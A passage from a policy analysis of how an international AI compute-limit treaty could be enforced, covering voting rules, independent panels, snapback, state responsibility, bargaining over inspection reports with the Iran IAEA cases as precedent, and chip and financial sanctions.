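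National findings would be more useful under the MIRI draft, because the technical body shares all its data with both powers. If Washington accused Beijing of a breach at a declared site, Chinese analysts would have the same logs and power readings. They might still reach the opposite verdict, but the governments would have to disagree about particular numbers. A treaty could require both to publish their calculations within a week of an accusation. Sharing data and calculations would help much less with an undeclared site, where the evidence would come mainly from spies and satellites.

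### A case against the United States or China

Suppose the United States accuses China of a secret training run. The result depends on which body decides:

| Deciding body | Rule | Could China block a finding or penalty alone? |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA Board | Majority of votes cast | No |
| OPCW's full membership | Two-thirds of votes cast | No |
| UN Security Council | Nine votes and no veto | Yes |
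| MIRI draft's Executive Council | Consensus | Yes |
| 15-member council in the companion text | Mostly majority | No |

Permanent members of the Security Council have used their vetoes to protect themselves. In 1986 the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply with an International Court of Justice judgment against it over its support for rebels in Nicaragua. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution deploring its invasion of Ukraine. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or force.

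The MIRI draft's rule would work better against a third country. If the two powers agreed that a company in a third country had trained a forbidden model, no one else could block the finding. But either power could veto a finding that its own protective action against that country had been unjustified.

No existing procedure is fast enough to stop a short training run. The Board found against Syria three years and nine months after the reactor's destruction. Even the North Korean case took 51 days, while 10,000 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in three days. A finding made after such a run could still justify penalties and the removal of the chips. A run of 10^26 FLOP on the same cluster would have almost four-fifths of its training left after two months, so a finding by then could still come in time to stop it.

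### Taking away the accused's vote

The obvious remedy is to bar a state from voting on its own case, but a council of two is too small to do this fairly. On a council of 15, excluding both the accuser and the accused would leave 13 members to vote, and a majority of seven would decide the case.

Those 13 governments would hardly be neutral, since most would trade with both powers and some would depend on one of them for chips or military protection. Many would probably abstain. Counting only votes for and against would make abstentions less likely to block a finding. The 87 votes that suspended Syria at the OPCW came from fewer than half of its 193 members.

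### An independent panel

Experts who don't represent governments could make the finding instead. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases had an enforcement branch of ten people who served in a personal capacity. In April 2008 the branch found that Greece's system for counting its emissions did not meet the rules, and it suspended the country from emissions trading. The case resembles one about a false chip declaration, because the branch had to assess an inventory and did not need to show that anyone had lied.

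Under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, a panel's ruling stands unless every member, including the country that won the case, agrees to reject it. Before these rules took effect in 1995, any country that lost a trade case could block adoption of the ruling. A compute agreement could apply the WTO rule to findings of fact and still require a vote on penalties. The panel would find that China or the United States had exceeded the limit, and each government would then decide how to respond.

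States can still block appointments to a panel or ignore its findings. The WTO's appeals body stopped hearing cases in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. Drafters could guard against this by naming the panel when the agreement takes effect and letting an outside official fill vacancies. Under a similar rule in the Law of the Sea Convention, the president of another tribunal appointed the missing arbitrators when China refused to take part in a case that the Philippines brought over the South China Sea. The panel ruled mostly against China in 2016, and China declared the ruling void.

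A panel would also need access to the evidence. The United States and China might refuse to show their best intelligence to foreign experts, and the panel would then have to rely on the technical body's data, commercial satellite images and what inspectors had seen. It could therefore decide a dispute about a declared data centre more easily than one about a hidden bunker.

### Snapback and the 2015 Iran deal

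Snapback is a rule by which lifted sanctions return automatically unless there is a vote to keep them lifted. The United States and its partners wanted it in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran because they expected Russia or China to veto any new sanctions. Security Council Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, reversed the usual question:

1. A state that takes part in the deal notifies the Council that it believes Iran has seriously failed to perform its commitments.
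2. The Council has 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the old sanctions lifted.
3. If that resolution fails, or if one permanent member vetoes it, the sanctions return.

The accuser therefore held the useful veto, and Iran's friends could not protect it by voting no.

The first attempt failed because of a dispute over who could start the process. The United States left the deal in 2018 but sent a notification in August 2020, claiming that the resolution still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members disputed its right to do so. The United States announced that the sanctions had returned, but almost every other government carried on as before.

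France, Germany and Britain, which had stayed in the deal, sent their own notification on 28 August 2025. By then Iran's stock of enriched uranium was more than 40 times the agreed limit. On 19 September four Council members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, nine voted against and two abstained. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension failed a week later by the same margin, and the sanctions returned on the night of 27 September.

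Russia, China and Iran called the notification invalid. They argued that the Europeans had skipped steps in the deal's dispute procedure and had broken their own promises by keeping sanctions they were due to lift in 2023. The Europeans replied that they had begun the dispute procedure in January 2020 and that Iran's breaches came first. The Europeans had the stronger case on the text, since the resolution requires only a notification by a participant that believes there has been serious non-performance. But in October 2025 Russia, China and Iran declared that the whole resolution had expired, and no court could settle the matter.

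Snapback can overcome a veto, but it can't make powerful states carry out a decision they reject. It also requires earlier sanctions to restore. Iran had been under UN sanctions before 2015, but the United States and China never have. A compute agreement could instead let approvals for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP lapse in both countries 72 hours after a formal accusation, unless both governments agreed to extend them. This would give the accused a reason to admit inspectors quickly. A false accusation would also hurt the accuser, whose own companies would have to stop too. The lapse would not stop training on a hidden cluster, because its owner would never have asked for approval.

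### When a state answers for a company

A council that has established the facts of a secret training run must still decide whether the state or only a company is responsible. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, a company's act counts as the state's if the company was exercising governmental powers, the state directed or controlled the act, or the state later adopted it as its own, but not merely because the state owns the company.

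The International Court of Justice applies a strict test of control when deciding whether a state is responsible for the acts of a private group. In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, it held the United States responsible for arming and training the rebels, but not for all the abuses they committed, because it had no proof that the United States had effective control of those operations. By the same reasoning, a ministry does not conduct an AI company's training run merely by giving the company cheap electricity and subsidised chips.

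*Treaty-Following AI* proposes to apply the Commission's articles to software as well, by attributing the acts of AI agents to the state that deploys them under a treaty. The proposal does not cover agents that private companies deploy, so it would not settle who is responsible if a company's software started a forbidden training run.

A state can also be in breach for failing to stop a private act. This duty, known as due diligence, requires serious effort but not success. The International Court of Justice applied such a duty in 2007, when it found that Serbia had not committed the genocide at Srebrenica but had broken its duty to try to prevent it. In 2011 an international tribunal on the law of the sea advised that even a duty to "ensure" good conduct by private mining companies requires only that a state do its utmost, and that riskier activities demand more care.

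Applied to a company's secret run, the two routes give these results:

| Government's conduct | Is the run the state's own act? | Did the state fail in due diligence? |
|---|---|---|
| It ordered or directed the run | Yes | No need to decide |
| It knew and did nothing | Probably not | Yes |
| It did not know and had barely checked | No | Yes |
| It checked properly, found the run and halted it | No | No |
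| It learned of the run and took over the model as its own | Yes | Probably |

Whether a government should have known about a cluster depends on the cluster's size. Officials could easily miss 24 chips in a laboratory, but they would struggle to explain overlooking 10,000 chips drawing 10 megawatts. In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice inferred that Albania knew of the mines in its waters from the close watch it kept on the strait. The court did not accept the mines' location as enough by itself to show knowledge. A treaty could spare a council this argument by presuming that a government knew of any cluster above a stated size unless the government proves otherwise.

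Treaties can also impose duties that don't depend on what senior officials knew. South Korea maintained that its scientists had acted without senior officials' knowledge, the Arms Control Association reported, but the state still had to answer for the missing declarations. The MIRI draft obliges each party to "ensure" that large clusters are in declared facilities. Given the 2011 opinion, drafters who want strict responsibility for missing chips should say so explicitly. An honest omission could then bring a light penalty, such as a fine or extra inspections, while a finding that the state had ordered a secret training run would require proof of direction or control.

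Rented chips need a separate rule because the company's home state and the state hosting the data centre may each deny responsibility for them. The MIRI draft forbids states to fund, host or supply banned research, so a company can't evade the ban by hiring staff in one country to operate chips in another. If drafters extended this prohibition to training runs, both states would be responsible, each for what it could have stopped.

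## Using a pending report as a bargaining tool

A pending report is an inspectorate's report, or a decision on it, that governments expect but have not yet received. A council that is about to find a state in breach can delay its decision to see what the state will offer in return for a different one. Most of the evidence on how such bargaining works comes from the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme. In 2005 and 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance but put off reporting it to the UN Security Council.

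### Why an unissued report gives leverage

A suspected state will make concessions to avoid a finding only before the council publishes it. After that, the state's reputation has suffered and other governments have started to prepare penalties. The accuser can offer to lift the penalties later, but lifting them may require votes it does not control.

The report's date also works as a deadline, which can force a divided government to decide. In September 2003 the IAEA's board gave Iran until the end of October to account for its past nuclear work. In *Beyond the Challenges Facing Iran and IAEA Concerning the Nuclear Dossier* (2005), a speech to Iranian officials, Hassan Rouhani, who later became president, recalled that Iran's atomic energy organisation had thought the matter minor while the foreign ministry expected serious trouble. After the board's resolution, the leadership put Rouhani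 in charge of the whole case.

Uncertainty about what the Security Council will do with a report also helps the accuser, because the accused state may fear the worst. If the Council receives the report and deadlocks, the state no longer has anything to fear from it and has no reason to make concessions.

### Who controls the date and the wording

The decision to refer a state to the Security Council is a "policy judgement" for the IAEA's board, ElBaradei said in *Transcript of the Director General's Press Statement on Iran* (IAEA, 2005). The governments that draft the board's resolutions therefore do the bargaining, and they can promise only outcomes they have the votes to secure.

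Under the MIRI draft, an accuser would have much less to bargain with, because the United States or China could veto a finding against itself and so would not offer concessions to delay one. If the United States suspected China, it would have to bargain with things it controls alone, such as its own published finding, its chip exports, or its inspectors' approval for Chinese training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

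### What each side can trade

| Offer | Made by | Can the side that made it take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Access for inspectors | Suspected party | Yes, but the inspectors remember what they saw |
| Halt to training | Suspected party | Yes, by restarting from the last saved version |
| Handing over saved versions of the model | Suspected party | Yes, if it has kept a copy |
| Surrendered chips | Suspected party | No, it would have to buy or make more |
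| Later date for the report | Accuser | Yes, if it still has the votes |
| Milder wording | Accuser | Not easily after publication |
| Eased sanctions | Accuser | Yes, if its partners agree |
| Permission to buy chips | Accuser | Only for chips not yet delivered |

In a fair exchange, both offers are equally easy to undo. Briefly postponing the report in return for a monitored halt to training is fair because each side can go back to where it was if the other cheats. An accuser that allowed chip deliveries in return for a halt would be worse off if the deal collapsed, since the suspected party could restart training with more hardware than before.

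### When waiting pays

A small model with invented numbers can show when delay is useful. Suppose that a state is training a forbidden model and that inspectors will soon report on it. Each further month of training is worth 5 points to the state. It would lose 60 points if the report led to penalties, and there is a 50 per cent chance that it would. The accuser will drop the matter if the state stops for good and surrenders its chips, which would cost the state 20 points. The state does better to settle when

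cost of the concession < chance of penalties × loss from penalties

Because 20 is less than 30, the state should settle, but it has no reason to hurry. If the accuser postpones the report by a month on the same terms, the state gains 5 points and can still settle for 20. It will therefore wait until the last day, and if it expects the accuser to keep postponing, it will never settle. The accuser can remove this incentive by making a halt to training a condition of any postponement, or by raising its demands by more than 5 points a month.

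A state has less reason to settle when its training run is nearly finished. Suppose the run needs four more months and the completed model is worth another 50 points. Even if penalties are certain, the state would gain 10 points by stalling until the end (20 + 50 − 60), whereas it would lose 20 by settling now. It would then negotiate only to buy time, so the accuser should issue the report at once unless it can get training stopped first.

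The accuser has its own calculation. Let V be the value of the concession to the accuser, R the value of issuing the report now, s the chance that the state settles by the new date, and h the harm from each month of further training. If the state doesn't settle, the accuser can still issue the report, so a delay of m months pays when

s × (V − R) > h × m

With V at 30, R at 10 and s at 50 per cent, the left side is 10. If training continues and does 5 points of harm a month, the accuser can wait up to two months. If the state halts training and inspectors can verify this, the harm might fall to 1 point a month, and the accuser could wait up to ten months.

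None of this works if the accused state thinks penalties are unlikely. If it puts the chance of penalties at 10 per cent, its expected loss is only 6 points, and it will refuse a concession that costs 20. The accuser then gains nothing by holding the report back, though it also loses little.

If inspectors found a 290-day training run of 10^26 FLOP two months after it began, postponing the report for three months without halting the run would let it pass the halfway point. A three-day run of 10^24 FLOP would be over before bargaining began, so the two sides could bargain only over the finished model and the chips.

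### Iran from 2003 to 2006

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was secretly building a plant at Natanz to enrich uranium. Enrichment can produce fuel for reactors or material for bombs. The United States wanted the IAEA's board to send the case to the Security Council. Britain, France and Germany feared another war like the one in Iraq and preferred to negotiate.

| Date | The board's decision on Iran | For, against, abstaining |
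|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2003 | Calls for a suspension of enrichment and a full account of past work | Consensus |
| 24 September 2005 | Finds non-compliance but leaves the date of the report to the Security Council open | 22, 1, 12 |
| 4 February 2006 | Reports Iran to the Security Council | 27, 3, 5 |
| 12 June 2025 | Finds non-compliance again and leaves the date open | 19, 3, 11 |
| 10 June 2026 | Repeats its demands and still holds back the report | 21, 3, 10 |
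| 9 September 2026 | Orders the report | 23, 3, 8 |

After the first of these decisions, a complete account of Iran's past work might itself be grounds for a referral, but an incomplete one would defy the board. Rouhani asked the three European foreign ministers what they would do if Iran told the truth. Under the deal they reached in Tehran on 21 October 2003, Iran would suspend enrichment, disclose its past work and sign an additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. In return, the Europeans would oppose a referral.

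The Europeans kept their promise in November 2003, when the United States pressed for a referral with support from Australia, Japan and South Korea. According to Rouhani, Iran's leaders had already decided to take all these steps even without a deal. If so, the Europeans made their promise in exchange for steps Iran would have taken anyway, although the threat of a referral had persuaded Iran to take them.

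The Tehran deal did not spell out what Iran had to suspend. In *European Efforts to Solve the Conflict over Iran's Nuclear Programme*, Meier (2013) explains that Iran took the promise to mean only that it would put no nuclear material into its centrifuges. The Europeans thought it also covered building and testing them. The Paris Agreement of 15 November 2004 settled the argument by stating that the suspension covered the manufacture, assembly and testing of centrifuges, and work at any plant that converts uranium into the gas they use.

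Iran had made good use of the gap. Kane (2006), in *Nuclear Decision-Making in Iran*, quotes Rouhani on the conversion plant at Isfahan: "by creating a calm environment, we were able to complete the work". Rouhani also said that Iran had gone from about 150 centrifuges at the start of the talks to about 500, and that it had suspended work only in areas where it had no technical problems. He was defending his policy to a domestic audience, so he had reason to exaggerate. Kane thinks he gave the speech in October or November 2004, though it did not appear in print until the following September. If so, the progress he described came mostly or entirely before the Paris Agreement closed the gap.

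The Paris Agreement held for less than nine months. In August 2005 the Europeans offered Iran a guaranteed supply of reactor fuel if it permanently gave up enrichment. Iran rejected the offer and restarted the Isfahan plant on 8 August. The Europeans then wanted an immediate referral, according to Arab News' *IAEA Passes EU's Iran Resolution* (2005), but they softened their draft.

In a resolution that September, the board found Iran in non-compliance but put off deciding the "timing and content" of its report to the Security Council, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005). The board also listed what Iran should do in the meantime, including suspending enrichment-related work again and giving inspectors access to certain military workshops. ElBaradei told reporters that the timing would depend on the negotiations and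 on Iran's cooperation over the next few weeks.

Iran did not suspend the work again. Russia offered Iran part-ownership of an enrichment plant on Russian soil, and Iran gave an ambiguous answer. On 10 January 2006 Iran took steps to restart enrichment itself.

The delay did win votes for the accusers. Russia and China had abstained in September 2005 but voted for the referral in February 2006. An earlier Arms Control Association article, also called *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, says the United States and Europe compromised in large part to win them over. The six governments met in London at the end of January and agreed to report Iran but to take no action in the Council before ElBaradei's next report in March (Security Council Report, 2006). In the model's terms, waiting raised the chance that penalties would follow.

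That last month produced no settlement. Iran's new president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, ordered enrichment to restart on the day of the vote, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Panel Puts Iran on Notice*. In April he announced that Iran had enriched uranium to 3.5 per cent, enough for reactor fuel. The Security Council imposed its first sanctions on 23 December 2006, more than three years after the United States first pushed for a referral.

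Rouhani believed that delay kept Iran's case out of the Security Council while American power was at its height after the invasion of Iraq, and gave Iran time to master the technology. He hoped the world would accept a finished programme, as it had accepted Pakistan's bomb and Brazil's enrichment. The Europeans believed that the talks made a military strike less likely and kept Iran from enriching uranium at Natanz for over two years. According to a leaked cable cited by Meier, Annalisa Giannella, a senior EU official, told American diplomats in December 2004 that the talks were "buying time" and that she had never heard an Iranian even hint at giving up enrichment.

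The Bush administration saw the Tehran deal as a concession that delayed the referral for years. The Washington Times (2006) quoted Rouhani as saying that American officials had warned the Europeans all along that Iran was deceiving them. His account supports the American view of Iran's motives but does not show that an earlier referral would have worked better. In 2003 Russia and China might well have blocked sanctions, and without a suspension Iran could have started enriching sooner.

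The case suggests that when a state that may be training a forbidden model makes an offer, officials should ask whether the offer stops the work that the state most needs to finish. A state that is short of chips loses little by pausing a training run while it keeps buying hardware. A state that hasn't settled on a training method could promise to leave its largest cluster idle and still run its experiments on small ones. A useful halt would cover construction, chip purchases and experiments as well as the training run, and list them as precisely as the Paris Agreement listed work on centrifuges.

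### The 2025 report and resolution

The IAEA sent its member states a report on Iran on 31 May 2025. It concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three sites, which had belonged to an organised secret programme that ran until the early 2000s. Inspectors could not tell whether Iran had used up the material, mixed it with declared stock or still had it.

On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in non-compliance and again postponed its report to the Security Council. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) contains almost the same clause on "timing and content" as the 2005 resolution. The board also backed the talks under way between the United States and Iran. Governments had again left Iran time to change the outcome, but Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day.

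Iran had treated even the postponed report as a hostile act. According to DW, its foreign ministry and atomic energy organisation said they had "no choice but to respond to this political resolution" and announced a new enrichment site and better centrifuges at an existing one. In August the three European governments offered to extend the deadline for snapback if Iran resumed talks, cooperated with inspectors and addressed concerns about its highly enriched uranium. The German Mission to the UN called these terms "fair and realistic", but Iran did not meet them.

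The board held back its report for almost 15 months before ordering it in September 2026. By then, Iran was at war with the United States and Israel and UN sanctions had already returned, so most of what Iran had to fear from a referral had already happened. Russia and China, whose votes had made the 2006 referral credible, opposed this one. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility", according to Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

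The American ambassador to the agency, speaking also for the three European governments, said the resolution was needed to show that safeguards obligations "are not optional". Iran's ambassador answered that American and Israeli strikes had made safe access to the bombed sites impossible. Later that month Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said Iran would accept verification as part of a wider agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran was still bargaining with access after its accusers had lost the use of their own bargaining tool, the threat of reporting Iran to the Security Council.

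### Chip controls as a bargaining counter

The United States and China have bargained over AI hardware more directly, though this is only an analogy. US export controls are one state's policy, which it may tighten or relax as it likes. China has not agreed to them, and no inspectorate reports on whether it complies.

In April 2025 the US government blocked Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier export rules. It reversed the decision in July, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked the reversal to a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. China had used its control of critical minerals as leverage in the tariff dispute (The Straits Times, *Five ways the US and China clash over AI*, 2026). After Trump and Xi met in South Korea that October, the US suspended for a year a rule that extended its restrictions to companies at least half-owned by blacklisted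 firms, and China suspended new controls on rare earths. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue.

The H200 offer may not have been worth much to China, and a state will give up little for a concession it expects to be able to do without. Bessent said in November 2026 that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy with a licence, but that Chinese orders were few because China was trying to build its own supply, The Straits Times reported.

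A study from 2 December 2026, the Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, compares a policy of deal-making with one of strict enforcement. Under the first, Chinese firms could rent American computing power through large US cloud companies. Under the second, the United States would stop smuggling, restrict rentals and withdraw licences for the H200. The research firm estimated how many times larger the stock of computing power in the United States would be than everything available to Chinese firms:

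| US policy | 2027 | 2030, if China's chip output grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal-making | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

How much the United States would lose by trading away the controls therefore depends heavily on how fast Chinese factories increase their output. If output grows slowly, a deal would give up most of a very large US lead. If it grows fast, the lead would shrink with or without a deal, so the United States would give up much less by agreeing to one. Neither government can be sure how fast output will grow, so they may find it hard to agree on what relaxing the controls is worth.

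The Rhodium Group thinks a muddled mix of the two policies is more likely than either one alone, partly because US officials fear Chinese retaliation. It also argues that both policies require the United States to stop chip smuggling and unregulated rentals first. The same would be true under a compute agreement, since a state that can get chips illegally has little reason to give anything up for permission to buy them.

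### Whether bargaining corrupts the inspectorate

If governments can trade away a finding, others may stop believing the inspectors. In September 2026, Iran's ambassador called the IAEA board's resolution a "political tool" that had ruined confidence in the agency's independence, according to The Times of Israel's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council for nuclear 'non-compliance'*. Iran had an interest in saying so, but governments on the other side have also tried to influence the agency's timing. *Iran reported to U.N. Security Council* (2006), citing al-Jazeera, described Western pressure on ElBaradei to finish a report before it was due in March. He refused, saying he had given Iran until then to answer his questions.

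Inspectors can also create this problem themselves by negotiating a settlement, which gives them a stake in reporting that it works. In 2007 ElBaradei agreed a plan with Iran to settle the remaining questions about its past work. The United States accused him of exceeding his mandate, and Meier writes that the Europeans feared the plan would make sanctions harder to carry out.

Bargaining may harm a state that has done nothing wrong. If a politicised council in the model above would wrongly punish an innocent state 20 per cent of the time, that state would concede up to 12 points to have the accusation dropped, which would give the accuser a reason to make more accusations. A delay may also serve private interests. The Rhodium Group recounts reports from November 2026 that the US Commerce Department had paused a chip-diversion investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted it.

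One objection to automatic verdicts is that they can end cooperation that inspectors need. In November 2025, the IAEA's board passed a resolution urging Iran to account for its enriched uranium, and Iran responded by cancelling an agreement with the agency on how to resume inspections at the bombed sites (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). In 1993, North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty after an ultimatum from the board. These reactions don't prove that silence would have kept these states cooperating, because a state that wants to stop cooperating will look for an excuse. Iran, for example, had already taken steps to restart enrichment in January 2006, before the board voted to report it.

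Both arguments carry less weight if governments bargain only over the consequences of a breach, not over the facts. The IAEA's board came close to this in 2005 and 2025, when the evidence and the finding were already public and only the referral was undecided. Under a compute agreement, an accuser that suppressed an inspection report in return for a concession would also leave the other parties unaware that they were at risk.

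### Rules for postponing a report

Fixed reporting dates are the simplest protection. If inspectors must publish what they know on a set day, neither side can get them to withhold the report or rush it. The suspected party also learns how long it has before the next report, so the interval must be short compared with a training run. The IAEA's quarterly schedule would suit a slow case about missing records, but not a training run that lasts a month. Inspectors would also need the right to report early when they find active training.

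Keeping negotiators separate from inspectors protects the inspectors' factual reports from bargaining, but not the formal decision on whether a state broke the agreement. In 2003 European governments negotiated with Iran while the IAEA investigated, so the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, did not have to defend the deal in his reports. But the same governments sat on the IAEA's board and toned down its resolutions to help their own talks. If an independent panel decided whether a breach had occurred, governments could bargain only over the penalties.

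A postponement should also expire automatically. The open-ended 2005 clause lasted about four months, and its 2025 successor lasted almost 15. After a last-minute change, the February 2006 resolution instead required the agency, as DW reported, to send ElBaradei's March report to the Security Council straight after the board met, so Iran could no longer gain time merely because the board failed to agree.

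Automatic publication would matter most under the MIRI draft, because the two powers hold vetoes. A rule could require inspectors to send their findings to all parties after seven days unless both powers agreed to wait. Any extension could depend on the suspected party keeping its chips switched off, as verified by a power meter, and could end as soon as the meter showed a rise in power use.

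## Economic sanctions and cutting off chips

If bargaining fails, other governments can try to make a breach too expensive to continue. A state that controls chips or money can often impose economic penalties without a vote in any council. The threat of these penalties deters some breaches, but it has little effect on a government that expects AI to give it a lasting lead over its rivals.

### The deterrence condition

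Iklé's point about detection, turned round, gives the condition for deterrence. The chance of detection (p) times the chance of a response (r) times the loss it imposes (C) must exceed the gain from cheating (G):

p × r × C > G

Suppose a breach has an 80 per cent chance of being detected, and a detected breach has a 50 per cent chance of drawing a response. The violator then has a 40 per cent chance of being penalised. If a forbidden model would earn the state $50 billion, the penalty would have to cost it more than $125 billion to deter it from training the model. Restrictions on a large country's exports could plausibly cost that much.

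A lasting lead in AI could be worth far more. If it kept output 2 per cent higher for twenty years in a $20 trillion economy, roughly the size of China's, the gain would be $8 trillion. The loss from sanctions would so have to exceed $20 trillion, a whole year's output, to deter cheating. Sanctions that cut output by 3 per cent for five years would cost $3 trillion, which is less than the gain from cheating even if detection and a response were both certain.

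A government might also expect the new AI to give it a military or economic lead that would force others to lift the sanctions. If it thought this would happen after a year, it would expect to lose only $600 billion. And if it believed that its rival was cheating too, avoiding the harm of coming second would be another reason to go ahead.

A response deters more if it also takes away what the violator gained. Let s be the share of the gain that the response removes. The condition becomes

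p × r × (C + s × G) > G

If detection followed by a response is 90 per cent likely, a trade loss of $3 trillion amounts to an expected loss of $2.7 trillion, compared with the $8 trillion gain from cheating. If the same response also stopped the training run early enough to remove 95 per cent of the gain, the expected loss would rise to about $9.5 trillion and cheating would no longer be worthwhile. Economic penalties vary widely in how much of the gain they can remove.

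### The penalties in order of severity

| Penalty | Who can impose it | How soon it bites | Cost to the sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra monitoring | MIRI draft's council | Days to weeks | Inspectors' time |
| Surrender of AI hardware | MIRI draft's council, if the violator complies | When the chips leave the site | Very little |
| Ban on new chips | United States, with Taiwan and South Korea | Months to years | Lost sales, retaliation |
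| Ban on chipmaking equipment and parts | United States, Netherlands, Japan | Months to years | Lost sales, retaliation |
| Denial of cloud access | States that host the data centres or supply their chips | Minutes once the operator acts, but months under current US procedure | Lost rent |
| Financial sanctions | United States, European Union, or the UN Security Council if no permanent member vetoes them | Days for frozen assets, years for the wider economy | Disrupted trade and finance, retaliation |

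Extra monitoring and the surrender of hardware place little burden on the other parties, and both reduce what the violator can gain from a second attempt. But the United States or China could veto either penalty in the MIRI draft's council, and a third country could refuse to hand over its chips. Scher and colleagues then propose diplomacy, visa bans and economic sanctions. They also suggest offering countries benefits for joining the agreement, such as access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, which the coalition could later withdraw from a violator.

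A ban on new chips does not stop a training run that is already under way, and existing chips wear out slowly. In its report on Llama 3, Meta attributed 220 interruptions over 54 days to faulty chips or their memory. Even if each fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost only about 9 per cent of its 16,384 chips in a year. At that rate, a cluster without replacements would still have more than half its chips after seven years.

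A chip ban matters more in a contest that lasts for years, because it can stop a secret programme from adding the hardware that shortens the response window in Gan's model. The ban can also be partial. In January 2026, the United States set conditions for selling some AI chips to China, including a cap on shipments of each product at half the volume sold for use in the United States (Federal Register, 2026). Governments could lower such a cap in steps as a violator's conduct got worse.

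Bans on chipmaking equipment take longer to work, because a factory can keep running the machines it has until it needs parts or repairs. The bans also need more partners, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing circuits on chips, and Japanese firms supply other essential equipment. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology, VOA reported. The signatories included Japan and South Korea but not the Netherlands or Taiwan.

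Cutting off cloud access is the only one of these trade measures that can remove computing power already in use. A cloud company can close a customer's account in minutes, and it may do so before any law requires it. Oracle cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent in early November 2026 after American officials expressed concern, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. Cutting off cloud access has no effect on a cluster that the violator owns and keeps in its own territory.

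Financial sanctions do the widest damage. Within days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. But Russia's economy shrank by only 1 or 2 per cent that year and grew again the next, and the war went on. Similar measures against China would hurt the countries imposing them far more than the sanctions on Russia did, because they trade much more with China.

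The penalties are also much easier to use against China than against the United States. American companies design most of the world's AI chips, and the governments of Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would hesitate to cut off a country that helps defend them. If the United States were the suspected party, China would have to rely mainly on restricting its own exports.

### China's leverage in critical minerals

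Those exports include rare-earth magnets, which go into cars, missiles and robots. China controls about 80 per cent of several layers of the supply chain for humanoid robots, including these magnets, The Straits Times reported. In April 2025 China began to require licences for exports of seven rare earths and related magnets, in response to new American tariffs. By the end of May a shortage of magnets had forced Ford to stop production at its Chicago plant for a week.

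Retaliation of this kind can hurt within two months, while a ban on new chips may take years to shrink the violator's stock. The government imposing the ban would therefore face complaints from its own manufacturers long before it could show any result. Chinese officials could also target the chip industry itself. Controls they announced in October 2025, and later suspended, would have required case-by-case review of rare earths for advanced chipmaking.

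Both kinds of leverage weaken with use. China withheld rare earths from Japan during a territorial dispute in 2010, and over the next decade Japan cut China's share of its supply from about 90 per cent to about 60 per cent. US rules due to start in January 2027 would stop defence contractors from buying a range of materials mined or processed in China. Chinese chipmakers have the same reason to replace American products. A government that uses its leverage over a minor breach may have less left for a serious one.

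### How often sanctions change policy

The best-known study of sanctions is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott, Kimberly Elliott and Barbara Oegg. Its third edition (2007) covers 204 episodes since the First World War. It scores each episode from 1 to 4 on two measures: how far the sender got what it wanted, and how much the sanctions contributed. An episode counts as a success if the product of the two scores is 9 or more.

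| Sender's goal | Successes | Episodes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest change of policy | 22 | 43 | 51% |
| Change of regime | 25 | 80 | 31% |
| Stopping a military adventure | 4 | 19 | 21% |
| Weakening a military | 9 | 29 | 31% |
| Other major change of policy | 10 | 33 | 30% |
| All | 70 | 204 | 34% |

Getting a company to register a forgotten cluster would be a modest goal for sanctions. Forcing a government to give up a secret programme it considers vital is closer to trying to weaken its military, and sanctions with that military aim worked in fewer than a third of cases.

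Robert Pape, a political scientist, thought even these rates far too high. In "Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work" (*International Security*, 1997) he re-examined the 40 successes among the 115 cases in the book's second edition. He found that force or the threat of it had settled 18 of them, the target had conceded nothing in eight, six were ordinary trade disputes, and three were impossible to judge. That left five successes, or 4 per cent of the 115. Elliott replied that sanctions seldom operate alone, and that she and her colleagues had asked only whether sanctions had contributed to the result.

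The two sides were answering different questions, and Pape's matters more here because a government that has ruled out force wants to know what sanctions can do without it. His figure of 4 per cent still probably understates their value, because his cases include very few threats that worked without being carried out. Daniel Drezner argued in "The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion" (*International Organization*, 2003) that targets who are willing to give way often do so at the threat stage. Senders therefore impose sanctions mostly on the targets least likely to yield.

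"The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions" (Nicholas Miller, *International Organization*, 2014) examines US laws of the 1970s that threatened to cut off aid to countries seeking nuclear weapons. After those laws, countries that depended heavily on the United States rarely started weapons programmes. The countries that did start them had less to lose, and sanctions usually failed to stop them. A credible threat to cut off chips might likewise deter a country that buys all its chips from American companies. It would deter China less as Chinese factories produce more.

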